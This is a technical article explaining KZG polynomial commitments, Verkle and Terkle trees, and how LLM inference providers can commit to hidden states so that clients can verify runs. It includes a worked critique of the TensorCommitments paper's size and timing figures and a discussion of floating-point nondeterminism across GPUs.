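The blog post *Pairing-based polynomial commitments and Kate polynomial commitments* calls the secret "toxic waste". In a set-up ceremony, several people create the reference string together so that none of them ever holds the whole secret.

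Suppose Alice picks the secret number 2 and publishes $g^2$ and $g^4$. Bob picks 5. He raises Alice's first element to the power 5 and her second to the power 25, which gives $g^{10}$ and $g^{100}$. The string now encodes $\tau = 2 \times 5 = 10$, but Alice knows only the 2 and Bob only the 5. More participants can continue in the same way. An attacker needs every participant's number to reconstruct $\tau$, so the string is safe as long as one participant deletes their number and tells nobody.

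Anyone can check the result with pairings. If $e(g^{100}, g) = e(g^{10}, g^{10})$, the exponent in the second element is the square of the exponent in the first. Bob also publishes $g^5$ with a proof that he knows the exponent, and the test $e(g^{10}, g) = e(g^2, g^5)$ shows that he built on Alice's string instead of replacing it. Kate and colleagues had already proposed that several parties share the set-up. They pointed out that many systems can reuse the same parameters, because anyone can verify them and nobody needs the secret afterwards.

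The last participant, Bob, can bias the outcome by trying several numbers and keeping one that gives a string he likes, such as one that starts with a zero. According to *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments*, an online explanation of the scheme, Cohen and colleagues showed that the ceremony tolerates this kind of bias, so it needs no final contribution from a public source of randomness.

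Cryptology City's *KZG10 Constant size commitments to polynomials and their applications* lists the blockchain Ethereum among the users of KZG commitments, and Ethereum held a ceremony for them. But a string from one ceremony does not suit every system. Lim and Yong, whose experiments use a KZG variant called HyperKZG on the curve BN254, write that a real deployment would need parameters for the correct curve, in the correct format and of sufficient size.

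The string needs roughly one group element per list entry, so a list of a million entries needs a string of about 48 MB on BLS12-381. Baser and colleagues use an 80.6 MB string for LLaMA2-13B and generate it once for all inferences.

A client that distrusts every ceremony could also create the string itself and send it to the provider. The client would then know $\tau$, but the provider would not, so binding would still protect the client. However, the openings would not convince anyone else, because the client could have forged them. They would be useless as evidence in a payment dispute, for example.

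### Opening many positions at once

Kate and colleagues also describe batch opening, which proves the values at many positions with a single group element.

Suppose the prover opens positions 0 and 2 of the list, which hold 5 and 13. The line through these two points is $r(X) = 4X + 5$. Subtracting it from $f$ leaves a polynomial that is zero at both positions and is therefore divisible by $X(X-2)$:

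$$f(X) - r(X) = X^2 - 2X = 1 \cdot X(X - 2)$$

The quotient is 1, so the proof is $g^1$. At $\tau = 10$, the left side is $24 - 45 = -21$, which is 80 modulo 101, and the right side is $10 \times 8 = 80$.

For a set of positions $B$, let $r$ be the polynomial of lowest degree through the claimed values, and let $Z(X)$ be the product of the factors $X - i$ for all positions $i$ in $B$. The verifier computes $g^{r(\tau)}$ and $g^{Z(\tau)}$ from the reference string and checks

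$$e(C \cdot g^{-r(\tau)},\, g) = e(\pi_B,\, g^{Z(\tau)})$$

The proof takes 48 bytes for a thousand positions, compared with 48,000 for a thousand separate proofs. The prover must still send the values, and the verifier does more work as their number grows because it has to construct $r$ and $Z$.

Batch opening also needs a stronger assumption. Proving that a batch proof cannot contradict a single opening requires multiplying two unknown exponents. Only a pairing can do this, and its result is in the target group. Kate and colleagues therefore assume that no efficient attacker can find a number $c$ together with $e(g,g)^{1/(\tau+c)}$. Anyone who could break $t$-SDH could also break this bilinear version by applying one pairing, but nobody has shown the reverse. Rothmann's computer-checked proofs cover batch opening under this assumption.

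### Tensors: one quotient per axis

The hidden states of a run have several axes, such as layer, token and position within the vector. *Signatures of Correct Computation* (Papamanthou, Shi and Tamassia, 2011) extended the idea to polynomials in several variables. Baser and colleagues apply its construction to tensors, with one variable per axis.

Take a tensor with two rows and two columns:

| | $Y = 0$ | $Y = 1$ |
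|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$ | 1 | 4 |
| $X = 1$ | 3 | 10 |

The polynomial $f(X, Y) = 1 + 2X + 3Y + 4XY$ takes these four values. To open the entry at $(1, 1)$, the prover first divides by $X - 1$. The remainder no longer contains $X$:

$$f(X,Y) = (2 + 4Y)(X - 1) + (3 + 7Y)$$

It then divides the remainder by $Y - 1$:

$$3 + 7Y = 7(Y - 1) + 10$$

The last remainder, 10, is the value of the entry. The two quotients, $2 + 4Y$ and $7$, make up the proof, because together the divisions give

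$$f(X, Y) - 10 = (2 + 4Y)(X - 1) + 7(Y - 1)$$

Each axis has its own secret, here $\tau_1 = 10$ for $X$ and $\tau_2 = 20$ for $Y$. Modulo 101, $f$ equals 73 and the quotients are 82 and 7. The left side is $73 - 10 = 63$, and the right side is $82 \times 9 + 7 \times 19 = 871$, which reduces to 63 modulo 101.

For a tensor with $m$ axes, opened at position $\omega = (\omega_1, \ldots, \omega_m)$ with proof elements $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m$, the verifier checks

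$$e(C \cdot g^{-y},\, g) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} e(\pi_i,\, g^{\tau_i - \omega_i})$$

The commitment is still one group element, but the proof has one element per axis. On BLS12-381, an opening in a three-dimensional tensor takes 144 bytes, however long the axes are. The reference string needs one element for every combination of powers, or one per entry of the tensor.

Baser and colleagues accept longer proofs because interpolation is faster on a grid. In their measurements, interpolating 4,096 values took 4.1 seconds in a single row and 0.125 seconds in a 64-by-64 square. The gap is partly due to the choice of method. They compared three classical methods, and for a single row, a fast Fourier transform at specially chosen points is much faster than these.

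### Two values or two proofs

With several axes, the argument for position binding must account for several secrets. Baser and colleagues prove position binding from the $q$-strong bilinear Diffie–Hellman assumption ($q$-SBDH), which is another name for the bilinear assumption behind batch opening. Here $q$ is the highest power of $\tau$ that the attacker receives and is unrelated to the quotients.

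Suppose an attacker can open one position to two values, $y$ and $y'$, with proofs $\pi_i$ and $\pi'_i$. Dividing one verification equation by the other removes the commitment:

$$e(g, g)^{y' - y} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} e(\pi_i / \pi'_i,\, g^{\tau_i - \omega_i})$$

The proof then describes how someone could use this attacker to solve the $q$-SBDH problem for an unknown $\tau$. This person builds a reference string in which every secret depends on that one number. They guess the position $\omega$, choose random numbers $\psi_i$ with $\psi_1 = 1$, and arrange the string so that $\tau_i - \omega_i = \psi_i(\tau - \omega_1)$ on every axis. The attacker cannot distinguish this string from an ordinary one, because the secrets are still random. The right-hand side now has the single unknown factor $\tau - \omega_1$:

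$$e(g,g)^{y'-y} = e(g_\star, g)^{\tau - \omega_1}, \qquad g_\star = \prod_{i=1}^{m} (\pi_i/\pi'_i)^{\psi_i}$$

Every value needed to compute $g_\star$ is known. Raising $e(g_\star, g)$ to the power $1/(y'-y)$ gives $e(g,g)^{1/(\tau - \omega_1)}$, which no efficient attacker can find under the $q$-SBDH assumption.

This last step divides by $y' - y$, so it works only if the values differ. A second proof of the same value does not break the scheme. In the two-axis example, adding $2(Y-1)$ to the first quotient and subtracting $2(X-1)$ from the second leaves the total unchanged, because the extra terms cancel. At the secret point, the quotients change from 82 and 7 to 19 and 90. Since $19 \times 9 + 90 \times 19 = 1881$ is again 63 modulo 101, the new proof still opens the entry to 10. With a single axis, each value has only one valid proof.

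### The price of the short proof

A hash tree has longer openings than KZG but avoids most of KZG's requirements. The two compare as follows for a list of a million entries.

| | Hash tree with SHA-256 | KZG on BLS12-381, one axis |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 32 bytes | 48 bytes |
| Proof for one entry | 640 bytes | 48 bytes |
| Set-up | Choice of hash function | Trusted creation of about a million group elements |
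| Prover's work per opening | Looking up 20 stored hashes | Dividing a polynomial and combining about a million group elements |
| Large quantum computer | No known practical attack | Can recover $\tau$ |

KZG is vulnerable to quantum computers because its security relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. Shor's algorithm would compute them efficiently on a sufficiently large quantum computer. Deleting $\tau$ after the ceremony does not prevent this attack, because the reference string contains $g^{\tau}$, from which an attacker could recover $\tau$. Recovering it once would be enough to forge openings for everyone who uses the same string. Checks that clients had already completed would remain valid, but a commitment stored for a later audit would no longer bind the provider. Hash functions are much less exposed, since known quantum attacks on them only speed up brute-force search,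 and longer outputs can compensate for that.

Ordinary computers could also become a threat if someone found a faster way to compute discrete logarithms. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased AI models had helped them find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms or say whether any of them use elliptic curves.

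Some polynomial commitments need no trusted set-up. Baser and colleagues mention Bulletproofs, which still rely on discrete logarithms and take time proportional to the size of the data to verify. They also mention STARKs, proof systems built on hash functions, which should withstand quantum computers but have larger proofs.

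## Why small proofs matter, and how large they are for a whole run

For a list of a million entries, the proof that opens one entry is 640 bytes with a hash tree and 48 bytes with KZG. Both are tiny compared with the hidden states of a run, which can fill gigabytes. Whether the difference matters depends on how many openings people send or store.

### What a short opening is good for

For an occasional audit, proof size hardly matters. Over a fast connection, the extra 592 bytes arrive in well under a millisecond, and either proof fits in a single internet packet of about 1,500 bytes. The verifier usually also needs the inputs for recomputing the opened entry, and these tend to be larger than the proof.

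The difference in storage grows with the number of openings. If a provider answers a billion requests a day and stores one opening for each, the hash paths take up 640 GB a day, while the KZG proofs take up 48 GB. Storage is especially expensive on a public ledger such as a blockchain, where many computers keep a copy of every record and the sender pays by the byte.

A ledger also charges for computation, and a short proof does not always take less computation to check. The forum post *Multi-point KZG proof verification in the EVM* describes a program that checks batch openings on Ethereum. Whoever submits the proof must also supply the coefficients of $r$ and $Z$, the two polynomials in the batch check from the previous section. The program evaluates both polynomials at every opened position, so the fee rises with the number of opened entries.

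Proofs also add up in chains of AI agents. Baser and colleagues point out that an agent's wrong answer can become a tool call or a database entry that later steps use as fact. An agent at the end of a chain may therefore need evidence for every earlier step. For 100 steps with one opening each, that evidence takes up 64 kB as hash paths or 4.8 kB as KZG proofs.

Short proofs also help clients with slow or metered connections, but they can take longer to check. In *Ajtai vs Merkle vs Pedersen*, a benchmark by the blockchain software company Nethermind, one core of a desktop processor built a hash tree over about half a million numbers in 0.2 seconds. That is at least 2.5 million hashes per second, so checking a path of 27 hashes would take about 0.01 milliseconds. In TensorCommitments, Baser and colleagues' system, checking the openings takes 3.2 milliseconds because of the pairings. Neither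 check needs a GPU, and a KZG client needs only a few elements of the reference string to check a single opening.

A constant-size proof also hides how much data the provider committed to. LLaMA2-13B has 40 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, so each token produces 204,800 values. If every value is a leaf of a binary hash tree, a path of 27 hashes shows that the run had between 328 and 655 tokens. A client could subtract the tokens it can see and estimate the length of a secret system prompt. The provider can prevent this by padding every tree to the same depth. Padding to about a billion leaves would add three hashes, or 96 bytes, to this path.

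### Wider trees: hash, Verkle and Terkle

A hash tree can have more than two branches at each node. With $B$ branches it has only $\log_B n$ levels for $n$ leaves, but at each level the proof must include the hashes of all $B-1$ siblings:

$$\text{hash path} = (B-1) \cdot \log_B n \ \text{hashes}$$

Widening the tree adds sibling hashes to each proof faster than it removes levels, so a binary tree gives the shortest proof. Feist (2021), in *Verkle trie for Eth1 state*, calls a hash function "a poor vector commitment" because opening one input requires revealing all the others.

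A Verkle tree replaces the hash at each node with a vector commitment, such as KZG, to the list of the node's children. The prover can then open one child without sending its siblings. A path needs one opening per level, or $\log_B n$ in total, so a wider tree now means a shorter proof. The prover must also send the commitment of each node between the root and the leaf, because the verifier needs it to check the next opening. These commitments add $\log_B n - 1$ group elements.

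TensorCommitments uses a Terkle tree, which arranges each node's children in a tensor with $m$ axes. Each opening has one group element per axis, so the path contains $m \cdot \log_B n$ elements plus the intermediate commitments.

For a tree with $64^4$ leaves, about 16.8 million, one path has these sizes:

| Structure | Contents of the path | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Hash tree, $B = 2$ | 24 hashes | 768 bytes |
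| Hash tree, $B = 16$ | 90 hashes | 2,880 bytes |
| Hash tree, $B = 64$ | 252 hashes | 8,064 bytes |
| Verkle tree, $B = 64$ | 4 openings and 3 commitments | 336 bytes |
| Terkle tree, $B = 64$ as $4 \times 4 \times 4$ | 12 proof elements and 3 commitments | 720 bytes |

Baser and colleagues report that hash-tree proofs are 63 times larger. This is the ratio of 252 hashes to 4 openings at a branching factor of 64, which is a poor choice for a hash tree. A binary hash tree over the same leaves has a 768-byte path, only slightly longer than the Terkle tree's path in the table.

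They also state, incorrectly, that a Terkle tree has $1/m$ as many levels as a Verkle tree with the same branching factor, and therefore shorter proofs. Their formula for the depth is $\log_{B^m} n$, but $B$ already counts the children along all the axes. For the $4 \times 4 \times 4$ tree above, the formula gives two levels, which can hold only 4,096 leaves with 64 children per node. The tree needs four levels, the same as the Verkle tree, and each of its openings is three times as long.

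The root of a Terkle tree is always one group element, and a single opening has a constant size for a fixed number of axes. The path from the root to a leaf grows with the logarithm of the number of leaves, as in a hash tree.

### The opening for one run

Baser and colleagues report sizes for a 512-token run of LLaMA2-13B in which the provider keeps the residual stream. The stream contains $40 \times 5{,}120 \times 512$ values, about 105 million, which take up 210 MB at two bytes each. A binary hash tree with one value per leaf would have 27 levels.

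| Item | Terkle tree, as reported | Binary hash tree |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 48 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Path | 768 bytes (16 group elements) | 864 bytes (27 hashes) |
| Opened value | 32 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Challenge seed | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| **Total** | **880 bytes** | **930 bytes** |

Both sides work out the challenged positions from the challenge seed, a short random string. The paper's main comparison lists the Terkle total as 2 bytes per token, which is 880 bytes divided by 512 tokens, rounded up. By the same calculation, the hash tree also takes 2 bytes per token. The 880 bytes cover one opened value in the whole run, not one for each token, and exclude the data for checking the arithmetic.

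The reference string can have fewer elements than the run has values if the provider splits the values among several tensors and uses the same string for each. The string takes 80.6 MB, which at 48 bytes per element is about 1.68 million elements, or one for every 62 values. Baser and colleagues do not give the shape of their tree, but their figures fit two levels of tensors, each with eight axes of length six. Such a tensor has $6^8 = 1{,}679{,}616$ entries, and a string with that many elements takes 80.6 MB. A path through both levels has $2 \times 8 = 16$ proof elements, the number in their byte count. The 105 million values would then fill 63 tensors under one root.

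If this structure is right, the byte count omits the tensor's commitment, which sits between the root and the value. Including it raises the total from 880 to 928 bytes, two bytes less than the hash tree requires.

The Terkle path would stay the same size for any realistic run, because two levels of these tensors can hold about 2.8 trillion values, or nearly 14 million tokens. A hash tree's path would grow with longer runs, reaching 42 hashes, or 1,344 bytes, for that many values.

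A hash tree can also store several numbers in each leaf. With 16 two-byte numbers per leaf, the tree for the 512-token run has 23 levels, and an opening takes 768 bytes, including the 16 numbers. This suits a verifier that needs neighbouring values anyway.

### Opening many entries at once

Constant-size openings have a clear advantage when the verifier challenges many scattered entries. Suppose it picks 1,000 of the 105 million values at random. Because paths in a binary hash tree share their upper parts, the prover has to send about 16,000 hashes instead of 27,000, but these still take up more than 500 kB.

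With KZG, one 48-byte batch proof would be enough if a single commitment covered all the values, but the reference string would then take 5 GB. A Verkle tree avoids such a long string. According to a post in the forum thread *Open problem*, the prover can merge all the KZG proofs in such a tree into one, and then only needs to send the intermediate commitments with it. In the post's example, the tree has $2^{30}$ leaves and $2^{16}$ branches per node, so each opened entry needs about one extra group element, which is roughly a twentieth of the size of a hash path.

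In a two-level Verkle tree with 1.68 million children per node, the 105 million values again fill 63 nodes. A proof includes at most 63 intermediate commitments, however many entries the verifier challenges, so the proof for 1,000 entries takes about 3 kB. The prover also sends the 1,000 values, as it does with a hash tree.

Baser and colleagues describe opening each entry separately, without merging the proofs. In the eight-axis tree suggested by their figures, 1,000 entries would need about 410 kB of proofs even if entries in the same tensor shared one opening at the root, which is not much less than the hash tree needs. *Boomy*, by Lavaur and Lacan, extends batch opening to polynomials in several variables, which suggests a way to reduce this size.

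Hash-tree proofs are much smaller when the challenged entries are neighbours. An aligned block of 4,096 leaves forms a complete subtree, so the verifier can compute that subtree's root from the values it receives. It then needs only 15 more hashes, or 480 bytes, to compute the root of the whole tree.

Creating many proofs is slow if the prover starts from scratch each time, because each one requires computing over the whole list. Tomescu, Abraham and colleagues (2020), in *Aggregatable Subvector Commitments for Stateless Cryptocurrencies*, show how to compute the proofs for all $n$ positions together in about $n \log n$ steps instead of $n^2$. For a node with 1.68 million entries, this takes about 35 million steps instead of 2.8 trillion.

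### What the run costs the provider and the client

Baser and colleagues break down the time for the LLaMA2-13B run, whose inference takes 10.165 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU.

| Party | Stage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Copying the states from the GPU to the host computer | 7.1 ms |
| Provider | Rearranging them into a tensor | 1.6 ms |
| Provider | Interpolation | 47.8 ms |
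| Provider | Commitments | 3.5 ms |
| Provider | Building the tree | 6.3 ms |
| Provider | Computing the quotients for the opening | 29.1 ms |
| Provider | Turning the quotients into a proof | 3.2 ms |
| **Provider** | **Total** | **98.6 ms** |
| Client | Checking the openings | 3.2 ms |
| Client | Checking the arithmetic | 8.99 ms |
| **Client** | **Total** | **12.19 ms** |

The provider's work takes 0.97% of the inference time, and the client's takes 0.12%. Polynomial arithmetic (interpolation and the quotients) takes more than three quarters of the provider's time. Baser and colleagues argue that with overhead this low, a provider could prove every inference instead of a few exceptional ones. They also report an overhead below 1% for three newer models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B.

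The time the provider needs appears to depend more on the amount of hidden state than on the number of weights. Mixtral 8×7B has 47 billion weights but sends each token through only some of its "experts", which are alternative feed-forward blocks. The provider needed 94.7 ms with two of the eight experts active, slightly less than for LLaMA2-13B, and 148 ms with four active.

It is unclear how many values the main cost table covers. Copying all 105 million values of the residual stream in 7.1 ms would require about 30 GB per second, just below the limit of an A100's connection to its host, so the copying time could apply to the whole stream. The times for the later stages are harder to explain if they cover that many values, because committing to them all in 3.5 ms would mean combining 30 billion group elements per second.

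The interpolation time also conflicts with another measurement in the same paper. Interpolating 4,096 values in a 64-by-64 square took 125 ms, more than twice the 47.8 ms that the table gives for the entire run. Tensors with eight short axes need fewer steps per value, but even so, one tensor of 1.68 million values would take about 19 seconds at the same speed per step. Either the table comes from much faster code, or it covers only a small part of the hidden states. The paper does not explain the difference, so the 0.97% figure is not yet good evidence of the overhead of committing to a whole run.

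### The tree timings

In a separate experiment, Baser and colleagues compared the three kinds of tree at a branching factor of 64, with up to $64^4$ leaves. The hash tree was the fastest to build and to open, and the Verkle tree took about a hundred times as long as the hash tree to build. The Terkle tree was up to 29 times faster than the Verkle tree at building and up to 67 times faster at producing proofs. They reported verification times of 17 seconds for the hash tree, 63 ms for the Verkle tree and 12 ms for the Terkle tree.

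The 17 seconds cannot be the time to check one hash path. Such a path contains 252 sibling hashes, and 252 hashes take about a tenth of a millisecond at the speed in the Nethermind benchmark. Baser and colleagues attribute the steep rise in verification time to the 63 siblings on each level, but going from 64 leaves to 16.8 million only raises the total from 63 siblings to 252. Seventeen seconds is about one microsecond per leaf, so the program may have rehashed the whole tree, but this is a guess. The reported 1,416-fold advantage over hash trees depends entirely on the 17-second figure.

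The comparison with Verkle trees also has problems. The paper reports a 14-fold speed-up in verification, but its timings of 63 ms and 12 ms differ by a factor of only about 5. Even that is surprising, because a Verkle check needs two pairings per level and a Terkle check needs one more than the number of axes. An earlier version of the paper used two pairings for any number of axes, which would reject honest openings of most tensors. Baser and colleagues later corrected the check but reported the same timings. Even with the old check, the two trees should have been about equally fast.

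The building times are also hard to attribute to the tensor shape. For each node, both trees must raise 64 group elements to large powers, each of which takes many group operations. This is far more work than interpolating 64 values, even with a slow method, so faster interpolation should make little difference. The paper gives no other explanation, but the experiment may have compared two implementations of different quality.

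### Is interpolation faster on a grid?

The case for tensors rests on faster interpolation. In the test with 4,096 values, the 64-by-64 square was 33 times faster than a single row. Baser and colleagues describe the cost by a formula for $m$ axes with $d$ points each:

$$\text{cost} \propto \binom{m+d}{m}^2$$

The binomial coefficient counts the coefficients of a polynomial whose exponents in each term add up to at most $d$. For the square, this gives $\binom{66}{2} = 2{,}145$ coefficients, which are too few to match 4,096 arbitrary values, so the polynomial cannot serve as a commitment to them. The commitment scheme uses a larger polynomial, with one coefficient for every value on the grid.

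In an appendix, Baser and colleagues explain that the formula counts the coefficients of the smaller polynomial, but they still use it to predict the advantage of Terkle trees over Verkle trees. The gap between the formula's count and the number of values widens with more axes. For eight axes of length six, the formula gives 3,003 coefficients for 1.68 million values.

The measured 33-fold speed-up is still about what the full polynomial should give. Classical interpolation along a row of $N$ values takes about $N^2$ steps, or 16.8 million for 4,096 values. With the values arranged in a $64 \times 64$ square, the prover can interpolate each row and then each column in $128 \times 64^2$ steps, or about 524,000, which is 32 times fewer. The smaller polynomial would have given a speed-up of only 3.6 times.

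Grids speed up the classical methods, but faster methods exist for a single row. One of them computes the commitment without interpolation.

#### The fast Fourier transform

The fast Fourier transform works when the prover places the list at chosen points instead of at 0, 1, 2 and so on. Modulo 101, the powers of 10 are 1, 10, 100 and 91, and then they repeat. Since 100 is $-1$ and 91 is $-10$, the four points form two pairs, $\pm 1$ and $\pm 10$, and the points in each pair have the same square.

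Take the polynomial $f(X) = X^2 + 2X + 5$ from the previous section and split it into its even part, $X^2 + 5$, and its odd part, $2X$. The even part is the same at both points of a pair, and the odd part only changes its sign:

| Points | Even part | Odd part | Values of $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ and $-1$ | 6 | $\pm 2$ | 8 and 4 |
| $10$ and $-10$ | 4 | $\pm 20$ | 24 and 85 |

Each part needs to be computed only once per pair. For longer lists, the squares of the points form pairs again, so the same method works at every stage and the total falls to about $N \log_2 N$ steps. Interpolation reverses the process. For the values 24 and 85, half their sum is the even part, 4, and half their difference is the odd part, 20 (all modulo 101).

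For 4,096 values, this takes about 49,000 steps, roughly a tenth as many as classical methods take for the 64-by-64 square. The BLS12-381 curve's field has suitable points for lists of up to $2^{32}$ entries, so this method would work for all the values of the LLaMA2-13B run.

#### A reference string in Lagrange form

The prover can also commit without finding the coefficients. For each position $i$, there is a Lagrange polynomial $\ell_i$ that equals 1 at that position and 0 at all the others. The polynomial through the values $v_0, v_1, \ldots$ is then a simple sum:

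$$f(X) = v_0\,\ell_0(X) + v_1\,\ell_1(X) + \cdots$$

Anyone can use the ordinary reference string to compute $g^{\ell_i(\tau)}$ for every position, without knowing the secret $\tau$. This has to happen only once. Afterwards, the prover raises each of these elements to the power of the corresponding value and multiplies the results:

$$C = (g^{\ell_0(\tau)})^{v_0} \cdot (g^{\ell_1(\tau)})^{v_1} \cdots$$

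For the list 5, 8, 13 at positions 0, 1 and 2, with $\tau = 10$, the three Lagrange polynomials equal 36, 21 and 45 modulo 101. The exponent of the commitment is $5 \times 36 + 8 \times 21 + 13 \times 45 = 933$, which reduces to 24. This is the same commitment as in the previous section, where the prover had to find the coefficients of $f$ first.

The exponents are now the hidden-state values themselves. If the provider encodes these values as small integers, exponentiation is much faster than with interpolated coefficients, which are usually spread across the whole field.

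Openings work the same way. To open position 2 as 13, the prover needs the quotient polynomial. Its value at any other position $j$ is $(v_j - 13)/(j - 2)$. At positions 0 and 1 this gives 4 and 5, which agrees with the quotient $X + 4$. Only the opened position needs a separate formula.

Lagrange strings work for tensors too, so TensorCommitments could use one to avoid the interpolation that takes 47.8 of its reported 98.6 ms. They also weaken the case for using several axes. With such a string, a Verkle tree with one axis and 1.68 million children per node needs no interpolation, and it opens a value of the LLaMA2-13B run with two proofs and one intermediate commitment, totaling 144 bytes. The same path takes 816 bytes with eight axes.

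## Choosing which hidden states to commit and how to encode them

A provider can commit to only some of the numbers a run produces. Its choice determines how small a piece of the computation a client can check later and how much data the provider must store until then.

### From every neuron to the last layer

The table compares five choices for LLaMA2-13B, which has 40 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, at two bytes per number.

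| Committed states | Computation between neighbouring committed states | Storage per token |
|---|---|---|
| All intermediate tensors | One neuron, or one entry of a matrix product | 33.1 MiB |
| Residual stream after every attention and feed-forward block | One block | 800 KiB |
| Residual stream after every layer | One layer | 400 KiB |
| Residual stream after every tenth layer | Ten layers | 40 KiB |
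| Last layer only | The whole run | 10 KiB |

If the provider commits to every neuron, a client can challenge a single weighted sum and locate an error exactly. However, committing to every neuron takes more than 80 times as much storage as committing to one state per layer. The provider would also have to use slower attention programs, because fast ones never write all their intermediate results to memory. The residual stream is easier to record because the model already passes it from layer to layer.

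Lim and Yong's system commits to the stream after every addition, or twice per layer. A model with $L$ layers then has $2L + 3$ pieces, including the embedding table and the final projection. Baser and colleagues commit only once per layer, which halves the storage but makes feed-forward blocks harder to check. A feed-forward block works on each token separately, so a client with the state just before the block can check it for one token using only that token's vector. Without this state, the client must first redo the attention block, which uses all earlier tokens.

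*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of independent machines that each run a group of consecutive layers and commit to the hidden states they pass on. The verifier therefore has to rerun a whole group, which requires a GPU that can hold the group's weights.

*TOPLOC* (2025) saves the most space. According to Wang and colleagues, the provider compresses the 128 largest values of the last layer into 258 bytes once every 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. A client has no intermediate state to start from, so it must rerun the entire model and cannot tell from a mismatch which layer was wrong.

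Even a complete and correct set of hidden states does not show how the provider chose the tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could write any text it liked, run the correct model once over the finished text, and report the resulting states, which would pass the check at every layer. The verifier must therefore also check that each token follows from the final scores. This is simple if the provider always picks the highest-scoring token, but if it samples at random, both sides need the same random seed.

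### One committed value per boundary

Neighbouring steps must share one committed value so that the provider cannot give them different versions of the same state. Sharing also makes an isolated false value easier to catch. In the toy model from the first section, suppose the provider runs the advertised model but replaces $x_3 = 14$ with 15 and leaves the other states unchanged. The second layer fails its check because it does not map 10 to 15, and the third fails because it does not map 15 to the recorded $x_4$. Lim and Yong note that a provider who wants only one step to fail has to recompute everything after the false value, so this kind of cheating saves little work.

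When different machines run neighbouring layers, the commitment can also show who changed a state. In VeriLLM, the machine that computes a state signs the commitment to it, and so does the scheduler that forwards the state. The next machine's work can then be checked against the state it received.

### From floating-point numbers to field elements

Computers store a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, much like scientific notation in base two. The mantissa holds the digits and the exponent sets their scale. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, stores only 7 bits of the mantissa, so the next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078125.

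A hash tree can take these bits directly, but KZG needs elements of a finite field. The provider therefore uses a fixed-point encoding, which multiplies every value by the same scale and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 10 and the small field of integers modulo 101, 1.4 becomes 14 and −0.5 becomes −5, which is equivalent to 96. Their sum is $14 + 96 = 110 \equiv 9 \pmod{101}$, the code for 0.9.

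Multiplying two encoded numbers also multiplies their scales. At a scale of 10, 1.4 and 0.3 are encoded as 14 and 3, and their product, $14 \times 3 = 42$, stands for 0.42 at a scale of 100. To return to a scale of 10, the provider has to divide 42 by 10 and round the result to 4. Without this step, the numbers would grow with every layer until they wrapped around the field. Rounding is not a field operation, so a system that computes entirely with encoded numbers needs an exact rule for it.

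### Why honest machines get different numbers

Floating-point addition rounds after every step, so the result can depend on the order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16:

| Order | First sum | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1$ | 0.0043 | 1.0043, rounded to 1.0078125 |
| $(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027$ | 1.0016, rounded to 1 | 1.0027, rounded to 1 |

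In the second order, both small numbers are lost to rounding because each is less than half the gap between 1 and the next BF16 number. With FP32, a 32-bit format, the two orders give the same result here, but they give different last bits for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

A GPU computes each entry of a matrix product by adding thousands of terms, many of them in parallel. How it groups them depends on the GPU type, the software version and the number of requests it handles at once. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of seven matrix multiplications run with identical inputs on three types of Nvidia GPU, using FP32 arithmetic and Nvidia's standard library. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three. Whenever the results from two GPUs differed, between 88% and 99% of the entries were different,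 though by no more than five millionths of the output's scale.

Differences this small can change the text if two tokens have almost equal scores. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which one model produced different scores on three inference systems and a different next token on one of them. Once one token changes, the rest of the answer can too. Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight reasoning model in BF16 with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always taking the most likely token. Across these combinations, the length of its answers to a set of mathematics problems had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

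A verifier can avoid this divergence by feeding the provider's own tokens into the model instead of generating new ones. Committed states help in the same way, because each check starts from the provider's recorded numbers and differences build up only until the next committed state. The more layers there are between two committed states, the larger these differences become, even when the provider is honest.

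### Why a plain hash rejects honest providers

Rounding differences don't stop an honest provider from opening its commitment, because the numbers it reveals are the ones it committed to, and they match the root. But an honest provider could fail a check in which the verifier recomputes a state and compares hashes, since changing a single bit changes the hash. If each of the 5,120 numbers in a vector had only a 1% chance of differing, independently of the others, the two hashes would match with a probability of $0.99^{5120}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-23}$.

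Rounding the numbers before hashing them often fails to make the hashes match, because nearly equal numbers can round differently. If one machine gets 0.3499 and another gets 0.3501, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.3 and 0.4. Two values that differ by $\delta$ round differently with a probability of about $\delta / s$, where $s$ is the rounding step. With a step 1,000 times larger than the noise, about five of the 5,120 values would still round differently, and the hashes would match only 0.6% of the time.

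Another approach is to make every GPU add in the same order. Cooper and colleagues wrote matrix-multiplication programs in which only the shape of the matrices determines the order. These gave identical bits on all three GPUs in all seven tests, so hashes would work for those steps. But the programs cover only the linear layers, and attention and normalization may still run different code on different GPUs. Providers would also have to give up faster code that Nvidia has tuned for each chip.

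### Committing to rounded values and allowing a tolerance

Baser and colleagues let the model run in floating point and encode its states afterwards. When the verifier checks an entry, it recomputes a value $\hat y$ from the committed inputs and accepts the committed value $y$ if

$$|\hat y - y| \leq \epsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

The tolerance $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ has to cover the floating-point differences between the two machines and the rounding in the encoding. Rounding introduces error twice, because the provider rounds the next state when encoding it, and the verifier recomputes that state from rounded numbers, whereas the provider used unrounded ones.

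We can estimate the second effect for an entry that is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs. If the encoding has a step of $s$, each input is off by at most $s/2$, so the error in the sum is at most

$$\frac{s}{2} \sum_{j=1}^{n} |w_j|$$

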